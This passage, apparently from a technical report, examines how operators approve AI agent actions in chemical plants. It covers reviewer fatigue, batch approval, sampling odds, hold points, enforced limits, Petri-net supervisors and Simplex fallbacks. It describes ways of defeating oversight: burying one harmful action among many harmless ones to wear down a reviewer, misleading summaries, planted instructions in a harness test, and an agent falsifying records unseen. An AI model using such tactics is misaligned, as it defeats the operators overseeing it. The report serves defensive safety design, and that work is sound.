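|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

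With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer lets through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while sending 64 percent of actions lets through 42 percent. Even the better policy involves 80 reviews, so the reviewer ends the simulation at the lowest reliability. Sending fewer actions would tire the reviewer less, but the guard's risk scores are not accurate enough to make that safer overall. The table therefore also suggests improving the guard, because one that was better at recognizing harmless actions could send fewer of them without letting more dangerous ones run.

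Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and says so plainly. The finding that less review can be safer depends on this assumption, and would not follow if reviewers stayed equally alert for hundreds of requests.

The model also differs from a control room in other ways. The simulated reviewer never recovers, even after a break. About two-thirds of the 125 actions are dangerous by the model's definition, whereas a plant would presumably only use an agent that proposed very few bad actions. The reviewer starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers caught about one dangerous command in six at the start of a session. The percentages therefore don't apply directly to a plant, but an engineer could reuse the method after measuring how often the plant's own operators catch bad requests early and late in a shift.

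Turan also simulated an attack in which one harmful action hides among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of the harmless actions for review, adding 50 of these actions gave the attack a 40 percent chance of success. When the guard sent only 26 percent, the attack had no chance until the attacker added about 100. A plant could have the same problem without an attacker. If a control loop is unstable, an agent may ask for approval of dozens of small corrections, and a request that needs careful review may arrive just after them.

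### Alarm rates and simulator experiments

Control rooms have long had guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. Two widely used documents, the ISA-18.2 standard and the EEMUA 191 guide, treat an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and about one every five minutes as the most an operator can manage in normal operation. Under ISA-18.2, ten alarms in ten minutes count as an alarm flood.

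These limits are for alarms, and an approval request may take more or less work than an alarm. But both need the same operator's attention, so a plant should count them together. An agent that asked for approval every five minutes would use up the whole manageable rate before any alarm sounded. In the upset described earlier, the agent's 1.5 proposals a minute would make 15 in ten minutes, a flood even without the alarms an upset usually brings.

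Habituation to approval requests can also create a new problem in the plant, because operators who are used to harmless requests may approve a bad one. With alarms, operators who are used to false ones may silence a real one, which lets an existing problem continue.

The content of the messages matters as well as their number. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* cites observations of nuclear plants in which more than half of the alarms were redundant and reduced operators' awareness of the situation. It also cites a finding that alarm episodes with a lot of information took longer to deal with than those with little. The fuller approval requests described in the previous section could slow reviewers in the same way.

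Several experiments have tested AI advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. For *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, mostly students, many of them on master's courses in chemical engineering. The volunteers dealt with three faults: failed pressure control in a methanol tank, loss of the nitrogen that maintains the tank's pressure, and a cooling fault that could overheat the reactor. All the volunteers had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had an AI aid that gave them a diagnosis, a forecast for the next ten minutes and a recommended action, such as setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic meters an hour.

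The group with the aid responded faster to the two tank faults, but the difference was not significant for the reactor fault, the most complex one. That group's answers to questions during the exercise showed less awareness of what the plant was doing. Yet the two groups rated their own awareness about equally in questionnaires afterwards. An operator who has lost track of the process may therefore not know it, so a plant should not rely on asking operators whether they still feel in control.

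It is less clear whether the aid made the work easier. Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that it can reduce workload. The group with the aid was less frustrated, but the two groups' overall workload scores did not differ significantly. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) later analysed data from 41 participants in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*. They found smaller pupils in the group with the aid, which suggests less mental effort, but heart rate, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly between the groups.

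The effect on performance is also uncertain. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better overall performance with the aid. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used data from the same experiments in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, but they averaged the three faults together and found better overall performance without the aid. Both analyses found that people reacted faster with it. Quick reactions are useful in an upset, but they could also result from people following advice without checking it.

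Eye tracking showed that participants with the aid looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the written procedures. Abbas and colleagues treated the suggested values as the best available and measured how closely people followed them. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether participants would have noticed bad advice. Each exercise lasted 15 to 18 minutes, too short to show what happens over a shift.

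The coding studies tested people on bad requests outside a plant, and the formaldehyde studies used a plant but did not test people on bad advice. Operators might do better than coding testers because they know their equipment, answer for the results and probably receive fewer requests. They might also do worse, because many work long night shifts, bad requests should be rare, and a harmful setpoint can look like any other number. Feedback is also slower. A developer often learns within seconds that a command was a mistake, while damage like the catalyst's takes months to show. Scrutiny probably falls with repetition in control rooms too, but neither set of studies shows how fast.

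### Fewer requests, rotation and test cases

Sending fewer requests is the most obvious remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven of them went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

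| Arrangement | Average number of requests | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18 | 59.6 percent |
| A model passes the doubtful actions to the person | 10 | 53.9 percent |
| The person sets "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6 percent |

The first two rows are the more useful comparison for a plant. The model removed eight of the required actions from the list but still sent all seven unwanted ones to people for review. People refused slightly fewer of the seven with the shorter list, though they should have refused more if a shorter list led to more careful review.

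Yan found that the rules did even worse. After adjusting for differences between actions, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who reviewed every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so lax rules were not the main reason. They then approved 66.8 percent of the unwanted actions that the rules sent back to them, compared with 40.3 percent for people who reviewed every action. Having written the rules may have made people feel that the remaining requests were already under control, but the experiment did not test this.

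The session took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to become fatigued. Fewer requests might still help over a twelve-hour shift. But the experiment shows that removing harmless requests is not enough to make people examine the rest. A plant can remove many harmless requests by having fixed software checks accept or reject routine actions, but it should not assume that its operators will then catch more of the bad requests.

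Requests can also look different depending on their risk. Operators habituate to familiar prompts, so a request to move an alarm limit should not look like one to change the reflux by one percent. For example, the operator might have to type the new alarm limit instead of pressing "approve". This will work only if such requests are rare, since people can get used to typing a number as well.

Rotating reviewers is another common suggestion. Yu and colleagues recommend it for code review, along with a second look at long runs of approvals by one person, but they tested neither. Rotation should help with tiredness and vigilance decline if it gives the operator a real break. It may only slow habituation, because each operator still sees the same kind of request. On Turan's assumed curve, one person reviewing 50 requests would catch 87 percent of the bad ones, while two people sharing them would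 catch all. In a real plant, however, the operator who takes over would know less about the last few hours.

A long run of approvals is easy to detect, but it can result from a good agent as well as a tired reviewer. A supervisor could learn more from the control system's records. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) studied 92 people on the formaldehyde simulator. They predicted who would handle a fault successfully from records of how quickly people reacted, which displays they opened and which alarms they acknowledged. For approvals, a plant could record whether the operator opened the reactor's trend before accepting a change to its temperature. Approving 50 changes in a row without opening the trend would strongly suggest that the operator was not thinking about them, although opening it would not prove that the operator was.

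The most direct way to measure scrutiny is to occasionally show the operator a bad request that cannot run and record the answer, as in Anthropic's experiment. These tests also make the operator see bad requests more often. If an agent makes one bad request in 1,000 and the plant adds one test for every 50 requests, the operator sees bad requests about 21 times as often. Anthropic used its false request only to measure people's attention, so its experiment does not show whether regular tests would keep operators alert.

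In a control room, the software should tell the operator that a request was a test immediately after the operator answers, because an operator who believes that the reactor is moving to 86 °C may take other steps to compensate. It should send no tests during an upset. The false requests should resemble mistakes that the agent could really make, such as a correct temperature with an alarm limit that moves too far. Otherwise, operators will learn to spot only the tests.

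Each operator's results would take time to become useful. If an operator catches 16 of 20 test cases, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 56 to 94 percent, and at one test a shift, 20 cases take at least a month. Combining all the operators' results is faster and is enough to show whether people catch fewer bad requests at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

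## One approval for many actions

An operator who answers 200 requests in a shift will probably read the last ones less carefully than the first. Batch approval replaces all 200 with a single request, which the operator has more time to review but which is much harder to judge.

### Four forms of batch approval

The forms differ in what the operator can know when signing.

| Form | What the operator approves | What may get no human review |
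|---|---|---|
| Signed list | Every action and value, all together | How the actions combine |
| Signed plan | A goal and an approach, before the agent works out the steps | The steps themselves |
| Sequence with hold points | One stretch of a sequence at a time, with a stop after each | How the steps within a stretch turn out while it runs |
| Review of exceptions or samples | The whole set, after looking at only the unusual or randomly chosen actions | All the other actions |

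An agent that has to switch the example plant from one product to another could submit a list of 200 setpoint changes and commands, or a plan such as "cool the reactor to 78 °C, clear the column, change the feed and restart". It could also run the changeover in four stages and wait for the operator after each, or run all of it and report only the steps that went differently from usual.

Software agents already use several of these forms. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, describes two research systems. IsolateGPT bundles related actions into one decision but still shows each action, and ACE asks for one decision on an abstract plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again for the finished code, which did not exist when the user approved the plan. Similarly, a plant's agent could turn an approved plan into a list of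 actions and show the operator the list before running it. Permission for everything an agent does in a session works more like a standing permission rule, because the operator has no list or plan to review.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen before the work begins is inadequate oversight by itself. Agents can also revise a plan after it has been approved. Zhang and colleagues built a tool called EffectMatch that ties each approval to a particular revision of the plan, so the approval lapses if the agent changes the plan.

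### What a sample can show

Suppose 2 of the 200 actions are harmful and the operator inspects 20 at random. The chance that a given harmful action falls outside the sample is 180 in 200. If it does, the chance that the other one does too is 179 in 199. Multiplying these, the chance that the operator inspects neither is about 81 percent.

| Actions inspected | Chance of seeing neither harmful action |
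|---|---|
| 20 | 81 percent |
| 50 | 56 percent |
| 100 | 25 percent |
| 155 | 5 percent |

The operator would have to inspect 155 actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the two, which is little less work than reading them all.

Sampling is more useful for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes over a long period. If a fraction p of its actions are faulty, the chance that n independent reviews find no fault is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on the fault rate of about 3/n. After 20 clean reviews, the fault rate could be as high as about 15 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reviews, or 50 hours of work at one a minute. Reviewers have to start the count again when the agent gets a new version of its model.

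Both calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes every fault they see. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the chance of missing both harmful actions in a sample of 20 rises from 81 to 90 percent, and the 3,000 reviews become 6,000. Reading all 200 actions doesn't solve this, because a reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent of harmful actions, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would still have a 75 percent chance of missing both.

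Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a fault. When Turan had people label the risk of 125 agent actions, their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The calculations also assume that faults do not depend on one another. The 81 percent figure applies only if each harmful action is harmful by itself. If two actions do harm only in combination, the reviewer has to see both, and a sample of 20 contains both only about 1 percent of the time.

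The 3/n bound requires the reviewed actions to be independent. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes a day, all based on one estimate of the feed's composition made that morning. If the estimate is wrong, all of that day's changes are wrong. Then 3,000 reviews that find no errors over 30 days provide only 30 independent observations, and the agent could still be wrong on about one day in ten.

### When every line is acceptable and the list is not

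A list of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs. Checking them all at one pair a second would take about five and a half hours, and some problems appear only when three or more actions combine. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines a type of failure in which each action looks safe in its immediate context but the sequence is unsafe. In its example, an agent reads an internal document that contains passwords and then sends an email. A monitor that judges each step separately would accept both.

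In the example plant, suppose an agent submits four changes to increase production. The column's cooling water valve is 60 percent open.

| Line | Change | Valve opening if only this line runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the reactor temperature from 78 to 81 °C | 70 percent |
| 2 | Raise the reactor feed from 2.0 to 2.2 cubic meters a minute | 72 percent |
| 3 | Raise the temperature low in the column by 2 °C | 72 percent |
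| 4 | Raise the reflux flow by 10 percent | 69 percent |

Each change sends more vapor to the condenser, which then needs more cooling water. If the effects add up, any two changes leave the valve at most 84 percent open, and any three at most 94 percent, so an operator who checked each change alone, every pair and every group of three would have found nothing wrong. All four together would need the valve to be 103 percent open, so it reaches its limit and the column pressure starts to rise.

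The order of the changes also matters. Suppose the agent adds a fifth line that raises the column pressure setpoint slightly. The vapor then condenses at a higher temperature, and the valve can close by 15 percentage points. With all five changes made, the valve would be 88 percent open, which is acceptable. It never opens further than that if the pressure change runs first, but if the pressure change runs last, the valve reaches its limit before that change can help.

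Editing the list can also make it unsafe. The fifth line does nothing for production, so a cautious operator might remove it and approve the other four. The software should recalculate the effects of the whole list whenever the operator removes a line.

A simple software check would catch this fault by going through the list in order and keeping a running total of the demand on each shared resource, such as cooling water, steam or free space in the reactor. For 200 actions, that takes 200 additions per resource, instead of the 19,900 comparisons needed to check every pair. The check would miss effects that cannot be summed, such as two changes that together make a control loop unstable, so the plant would still need to simulate the whole list.

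Operators may be tempted to judge a long list by its summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks using harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers. A summary could also mislead plant operators without an attacker, because "increase production by 10 percent" describes the four changes accurately but does not reveal the cooling water problem.

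### Whether people check plans more carefully

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If so, a plant could get more careful reviews by asking operators to approve plans instead of individual actions.

But plans may need changing more often than permission requests do. Suppose people scrutinize both equally, rejecting 90 percent of those that need changing and accepting everything else. The reported rates would then follow if 43 percent of plans and 3.3 percent of permission requests needed changing.

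That is quite plausible. A plan involves many choices that the user may care about, while Anthropic says that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users may also reject a plan simply to have it revised. Some other tools let users approve a plan with comments or changes, so the same objection might not count as a rejection there.

Users may also scrutinize plans better than permission requests, because plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms of what the user wants, which the user is well placed to judge. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a permission request and compare how often people notice it. Anthropic's tester experiment covered only permission requests.

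The figures show that people are willing to reject plans, so approving a plan is more than a formality, but they don't show that people would notice a dangerous step in one. An operator could probably tell from a plan that the agent had chosen the wrong product or a bad time for the changeover. But the overloaded cooling water valve would appear in the plan only if software had worked out the steps and simulated them.

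### Hold points

A hold point is a place in a procedure where work stops until a designated person has checked something. Hold points are older than automated procedures. *Action and hold point verification sign off in the same action step* (1992), part of a US Department of Energy standard for written procedures, gives an example in which workers tighten head bolts with a wrench set to 90 foot-pounds and an inspector signs off in the same step.

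Designers of automated procedures must decide where the procedures will pause. Chemical Processing's *Use Automation To Reduce Operator Stress, Increase Plant Safety* distinguishes prompted procedures, in which the operator acknowledges every step, from automated ones, which run a whole sequence unless the operator or the system intervenes. Hold points are a compromise in which the system runs several steps by itself and then waits for the operator.

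The International Society of Automation (ISA) standard *Procedure Automation for Continuous Process Operations* (2023) covers automated procedures for startups, shutdowns, abnormal situations, hold steps and changes of feed or output in plants that run continuously. It excludes procedures that run inside a safety instrumented system. Wilkins and Tennant explain in *Managing Infrequent Operational Procedures Is Critical to Safe Process Manufacturing* that each task in ISA's approach has three parts: a command that starts it, the action itself, and a check that the action worked. A person or the control system can do each part, so an operator might check what the system has done, or the reverse.

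Morgan, in *Automating procedures in the continuous process*, gives the example of a reactor whose contents must reach a set temperature before stirring starts. In a manual procedure, the operator presses a button to start stirring. In a computer-assisted one, the system reports that the temperature is right and waits for the operator to acknowledge it. In a fully automated one, the system starts stirring without asking anyone. Morgan also describes a fault state, in which the system waits for a recovery command before preparing the plant to restart, for example by draining off poor product.

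Automating a procedure can make it faster and more consistent. Wilkins and Tennant, who work for the supplier Yokogawa, report that operators at one Evonik chemical plant took from 2.5 to almost 5 hours to restart a unit. Automating the procedure cut average startup time by 30 percent for the distillation columns and 70 percent for the reactors. These gains came from writing down and automating a known procedure, so they are not evidence that an AI system could write a good one.

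Nuclear guidance is more specific about where the system should stop. NRC's *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Human Factors Issues* (2008), written for staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who review plant designs, gives examples of where hold points belong:

- A caution or warning applies to the next step.
- The operator has to make a decision or enter information.
- What comes next could put safety or the investment at risk, and the operator's involvement should reduce that risk significantly.
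- A person has to act or check something, for example because the system lacks the information.
- A colleague has to check the next step.
- The next step could affect compliance with the plant's technical specifications.

Under the same guidance, the system may recommend a procedure but should not select or start one. The operator should be able to interrupt the automation easily and go through the steps one at a time. The NRC later incorporated this guidance into its standard review plan, according to its *Interim Staff Guidance Associated with Digital Instrumentation & Controls*.

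The 2020 edition of the NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* describes how some new reactors divide their startup into several sequences. The system runs one sequence and stops, and the operator verifies the result and authorizes the next. At each stop, the screen should show what the system has done, what remains and whether the conditions for continuing are met. It should also list the available choices, such as continuing, going back or skipping a task, and the consequences of each. Alternatively, the system can verify each sequence itself and stop only for something unexpected, in which case the screen should explain what happened. The current edition, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), does not list the sections on procedures and automation among those it updated.

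The best arrangement may depend on the procedure. *A Levels-of-Automation Framework for Computerized Procedure Systems in Small Modular Reactors* (Choi and Kim, 2026) suggests more automation for long, routine procedures, during which attention fades, and less for emergencies, to preserve the operator's authority. The reactors it covers have passive safety systems that give operators a long time to respond. The argument for less automation in emergencies is weaker for the example plant, whose reactor can go from normal operation to a trip in four and a half minutes.

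### Whether AI-written sequences suit hold points

Hold points work when the plant can wait safely, the procedure stays the same, and the operator knows what the plant should look like at each stop.

An AI-written sequence can satisfy all three if the agent writes it early enough for engineers to test it, put it through management of change and lock its steps before anyone uses it. After that, it is an ordinary automated procedure, and it makes little difference that an AI system wrote it.

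A sequence that an agent writes each night for immediate use is harder to supervise. The NRC's guidance requires automated steps to be predictable and forbids the system from changing the approved procedure, but an agent might revise its steps whenever conditions change. The agent may also stop with the plant in a state the operator has never seen, leaving the operator little to compare it with.

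The agent should not decide alone where to stop, because it will tend to stop where it expects trouble and run the steps it has misjudged without a pause. Engineers can write fixed rules for this. In the example plant, one rule might require a stop before any command to start the standby pump, because no sensor shows whether a fitter has drained it. Another might forbid a stop while the reactor is filling with its outlet closed, since the level would keep rising while the agent waited.

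### Review by exception in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers use exception review on a large scale. They make medicines in separate quantities, called batches, and keep a record of how they made each one. *Case Study 7 Manufacturing Execution Systems Electronic Batch Records*, by Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz, describes systems that assemble these records automatically from equipment data and test results. To keep the records to a reasonable length, the systems report only exceptions and deviations, and people normally do not review the rest.

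Bosshard and colleagues consider this acceptable if the manufacturer has fully validated the process, equipment and systems, meaning it has documented evidence that they reliably do what they should. The reviewer then relies on earlier work that established which conditions produce good medicine. A record with no exceptions means that the process stayed within those conditions.

*Batch Record*, an article on European drug-manufacturing rules, explains that production staff and quality control each evaluate the batch record before it reaches the Qualified Person, who decides whether to release the batch. The rules also call for a system that indicates special observations and changes to critical data.

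The timing of the review is just as important. The manufacturer has made the medicine but hasn't released it, so a reviewer who finds a problem can still keep it from patients. But a setpoint change has already affected the plant by the time anyone reviews it. The drug industry's method therefore transfers best to decisions that a plant can delay until someone has reviewed them, such as releasing a tank of product or making a trial setting permanent.

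AI-written sequences usually fail the validation condition too. A drug manufacturer repeatedly makes the same product the same way, while an agent may combine settings that the plant has never used together. Exception rules detect only what somebody thought to define as abnormal. The four production changes above would raise no exception until the cooling water valve reached its limit, and the slow catalyst damage described earlier would raise none for months.

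An agent could meet the condition if it chose only from moves that engineers had already tested over a defined range of plant conditions. The exception rules could flag any new move, any new combination and any condition outside the range. They would flag many cases at first, and fewer as the engineers tested more combinations.

According to *What triggers the recent Changes in EU GMP?*, the draft European annex on AI in drug manufacturing requires a clearly defined use, validation, change control, performance monitoring and, where necessary, human review. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that the review of comments on this draft is complete.

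### Sizing and splitting a batch

An action that nobody can undo should have its own approval, however many other actions are proposed with it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls for separate approval of actions such as payments, deletions and software deployments. In a plant, irreversible actions would include draining a tank to waste or mixing two products. The other actions can share one approval if the list of actions includes steps for reversing them in a safe order.

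Splitting a batch by number alone can hide problems. A batch of 200 actions contains 19,900 pairs. Splitting it into ten lists of 20 separates the actions in 18,000 of those pairs, so a reviewer who reads one list at a time will never consider them together. Engineers should therefore group actions by what they affect. All the changes that need more cooling water belong in one list, even a long one, while changes to an unrelated water treatment unit can go in another.

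Actions that affect each other should be reviewed together but run one at a time, so that the operator or the software can see the effect of one before the next begins. For the example plant's column, that means waiting about an hour between changes.

Waiting after a change helps only if there is time for the effect to appear, the operator to notice it and the correction to work before the harm occurs. If a bad change could damage the column in 30 minutes but takes an hour to show on the screen, a hold point after the change is useless. The plant has to test such a change beforehand or use an interlock to prevent the damage.

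The operator's capacity also limits the size of a batch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, level of risk and period of time. A plant should count actions rather than approvals toward this limit, because otherwise a batch of 200 actions would count as one. The paper also suggests checking whether the limit is low enough by comparing the faults people find when they have plenty of time with those they find under a normal workload.

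Under these rules, the five production changes would go on one list. The operator would sign it after seeing a forecast that the cooling water valve would end up 88 percent open. The software would make the pressure change first, then the others an hour apart, checking the valve each time. If the valve was more than five percentage points from its forecast position, or if any change failed, the approval for the remaining changes would lapse and the software would request a new one from the operator.

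## Approving limits instead of actions

Even a well-ordered list covers only the actions on it, so an agent that adjusts a reactor around the clock will soon need another approval. A person can instead approve in advance which actions the agent may take, how far and how fast it may change each value, and when it must stop. The agent then acts within these limits without asking, and software or hardware that it cannot alter enforces them.

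For the example plant's second product, which runs at 78 °C, an engineer might sign these terms:

| Term | Signed limit |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Change the reactor temperature setpoint or the reflux flow setpoint, and nothing else |
| Bounds | Temperature from 76 to 80 °C, reflux within 5 percent of its normal flow |
| Rate of change | At most 1 °C or 1 percent at a time, with an hour between changes |
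| Stop conditions | Any active alarm, reactor level outside 55 to 65 percent, or cooling water valve more than 80 percent open |
| Expiry | After 30 days, or when the agent gets a new version of its model |

The upper bound is 80 °C because a setpoint of 81 °C would move the high-temperature alarm above the reactor's recorded limit.

When a stop condition occurs, the agent stops making changes and alerts the operator, while the ordinary controllers hold the last setpoints. This stop is much like the intervention points that CISA and its partners recommend.

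Under these terms, one signature could cover up to 720 changes in 30 days, so the engineer can justify spending a week deciding whether to sign. Signing the terms counts as a logic change, so it needs a management-of-change review, even though the individual changes do not.

### Fixed rule checks

The simplest way to enforce limits is to compare each command with the signed numbers. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes such checks on real equipment, an air-drying system of the kind used in industrial dry rooms. A language-model agent can change its setpoints through only one route, where software does the following:

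1. It checks the new value against absolute limits.
2. It checks the size of the step.
3. It checks how much the value has changed in the past hour and in total.
4. It checks how long the agent has waited since the last change.
5. It writes the value, reads it back and records the command.

The software needs several checks because each has gaps. An agent held only to a step limit could raise a temperature by one degree every second, and an hourly limit alone would still let the agent keep moving the temperature in the same direction all week. The software records refused commands as well as accepted ones.

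The rules also have to use the right sensor. The air-drying system mostly runs below 5 percent relative humidity, where its humidity sensors are unreliable, so its operating rules give priority to the dew-point sensors. A stop condition based on a humidity sensor could fail even if the software enforced it perfectly.

Fixed checks take little computation and, unlike Anthropic's classifier, don't depend on a model's judgment. But *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rule-based checks don't account for how the process will change over time. They can confirm that 80 °C is within bounds, but not that the column can handle the extra vapor on a hot afternoon.

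### Supervisors that allow only certain sequences

Numerical limits do not control the order of actions. A system that checks each command separately would let an agent stop the main discharge pump before starting the standby pump.

Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, enforce the order of actions with a Petri net, a mathematical model that tracks what has happened by moving marks between places. An action can run only if the marks it needs are present. Suppose starting the standby pump puts a mark in a place called "standby running", and stopping the main pump requires that mark. The agent then can't stop the main pump first, however it words the request.

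Some actions only test for a mark, but others use it up. An approval works in the second way. Each approval adds a mark and each execution removes one, so:

unspent approvals = approvals at the start + approvals given − executions

This number cannot fall below zero, so the agent can never execute an action more often than people have approved it. A stored "approved" flag would not provide this protection, because software can read the same flag any number of times.

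In the full design, a request has to pass four checks:

1. An interface translates the request into one of the actions in the net.
2. A validator accepts the arguments, which are the values that go with the action.
3. The net contains the marks that the action needs.
4. A supervisor confirms that the action cannot lead to a forbidden state.

Software works out the supervisor's rules in advance, starting from the forbidden states. It rules out every state from which an event that nobody can prevent, such as a pump failure, could lead to a forbidden one. It then treats those states as forbidden too and repeats the process until it finds no more. It also rules out states from which the plant can no longer finish its task.

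Gu and Zhu's example is an agent that releases new versions of a program. The net has only about 30 possible states, so software can examine them all. In one version of the example, a release went live by itself once the agent had started it. A safe supervisor had to block every release, because an incident might freeze releases while one was already under way. Adding a separate "publish" step, which the supervisor could still refuse, solved the problem.

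A plant has the same problem with actions that take effect late. Suppose an agent starts a new feed that takes ten minutes to reach the reactor through a pipe, and a reactor alarm sounds after five. Someone or something must still be able to keep the feed out, for example with a valve at the reactor inlet.

Gu and Zhu also tested the design with a script that imitated an agent under attack. A planted instruction made the script request an immediate release in up to half of its proposals. In 10,000 simulated runs at each setting, the design never allowed a release without approval. A simulated classifier let through unapproved releases in about 15 percent of runs even with no planted instructions, because the script sometimes requested a release too early by mistake and the classifier screened only for malicious requests.

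An agent may try again after a refusal, which takes time that an operator may not have during an upset. The most permissive safe supervisor doesn't always cause the fewest refusals. In one case, the agent was likely to ask for a release too early if it had run its tests but not its security scan. Making it run the scan before the tests cut the expected number of extra refusals from about 4.4 to 1.2.

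The net and its supervisor guarantee which actions occur, in what order and how often, but not their arguments. The net may represent "set the reactor to 79 °C" and "set the reactor to 97 °C" as the same action. The validator, which Gu and Zhu do not analyze, has to tell them apart. In a plant, the validator could be a set of fixed rule checks.

The guarantee also depends on the net matching the actual state of the plant. If a fitter drains the standby pump without reporting it, the net will still show the pump as ready. Gu and Zhu consider the translation step the most error-prone part. In a plant, a translation error might turn a command for one pump into a command for another.

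### Simulating the consequences

A simulation can reveal harmful effects that checks on bounds and sequences miss. The validator copies the plant's current state into a model, applies the proposed action and runs the model forward to see whether anything crosses a limit. It should also run the model without the action, because the plant may cross the limit anyway.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues describe agents that have a fixed time to find an acceptable action before a safety fallback takes over.

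A safety filter uses a similar prediction to correct an action instead of rejecting it. Suppose the example reactor is at 79 °C, the cooling water valve is 78 percent open, and the agent proposes 80 °C. If the model predicts that the valve would open to 81 percent, past the stop condition, the filter can send 79.5 °C instead. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies this idea to antibody production. Its filter learns a safety margin and makes the smallest change to the control input that satisfies the constraint with that margin.

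With per-action approval, if a filter changed the value, the system would run a value the operator had not approved. Approved limits avoid this problem because the engineer approves a range, so any value within that range is already approved.

Filters depend on their models but can tolerate some error. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested one on a vehicle avoiding obstacles. When friction was 70 percent of what the models assumed, the vehicle's planner was unsafe on 7 of 16 courses by itself and on 1 with the filter. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and a chemical plant's model can be wrong in many more ways.

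### The Simplex design

The Simplex design replaces an advanced controller when necessary, instead of correcting its actions. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to work published by Sha in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes it as a combination of a high-performance controller that uses machine learning, a simpler controller that engineers have verified, a way to switch between them, and a monitor. The advanced controller runs the process until the monitor detects that the process is approaching the edge of its safe region, and then the simpler controller takes over.

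The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose both discharge pumps fail in the example plant, and the simple controller responds by closing the feed valve, which takes 30 seconds. At a feed of 2 cubic meters a minute, the reactor level could rise another 3.3 percentage points while the valve closes, so the switch has to happen by about 86 percent to avoid the trip at 90 percent. At 3 cubic meters a minute, it has to happen before 85 percent.

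Engineers who cannot prove exactly where the safe region ends have to draw it smaller, so Simplex takes control away from the advanced controller earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents this as Simplex's main drawback. Safety filters, by contrast, can make the control signal chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth, which would wear out valves in a plant.

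The simple controller should not be a copy of the advanced one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicates can share the same design faults, and *GURU* reports that, among shared faults, those common to every identical copy are the main concern with digital controls in nuclear plants. The conventional rules that Google's operators could return to are a better model for a backup.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes adapting such safety designs to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail by reasoning badly and not following protocols. A reactor monitor can still detect the effects of a bad setpoint, whatever the agent's reason for choosing it. But it would not detect an agent falsifying a batch record, because that doesn't change any process variable.

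### The safety system as the last layer

A safety instrumented system doesn't need any information about the agent or its limits. In OperAItor, Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant for testing AI agents, the controllers and the agent request a valve position, and the safety system overrides the request if an interlock is active. The command reaches the valve only after this step. The agent cannot bypass the interlocks or change their thresholds.

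An override can still fail if the equipment it relies on is faulty. In one OperAItor fault, the reactor's vent valve loses most of its capacity, so an interlock's command to open it fully has little effect.

The safety system protects the plant partly by stopping production. In OperAItor, 6 of the 11 interlocks shut the plant down. Approved limits should therefore be well inside the trip thresholds. In the example plant, the agent has to stop at a reactor level of 65 percent, which is 25 percentage points below the trip threshold.

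### OperAItor's five set-ups

In November 2026, Vyas and Mercangöz used OperAItor to compare ways of checking an agent's actions. The simulated plant makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. They ran the plant through 20 fault scenarios: ten with one fault, seven with two and three with three. The faults included failed pumps, a leaking reflux drum and a loss of cooling to the column's condenser.

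The agent could propose up to three commands at a time, such as changing a setpoint, reducing the feed or starting a standby pump. In all five set-ups, software first rejected commands that were malformed or out of range. The set-ups differed in what happened next:

- **No validation:** the plant carried out the first proposal that passed the basic check.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model reviewed the proposal.
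- **Simulation:** a simulator predicted the next 30 minutes and compared the proposal with doing nothing.
- **Fixed checks:** the proposal had to pass the ADMIT gates T0 to T3.
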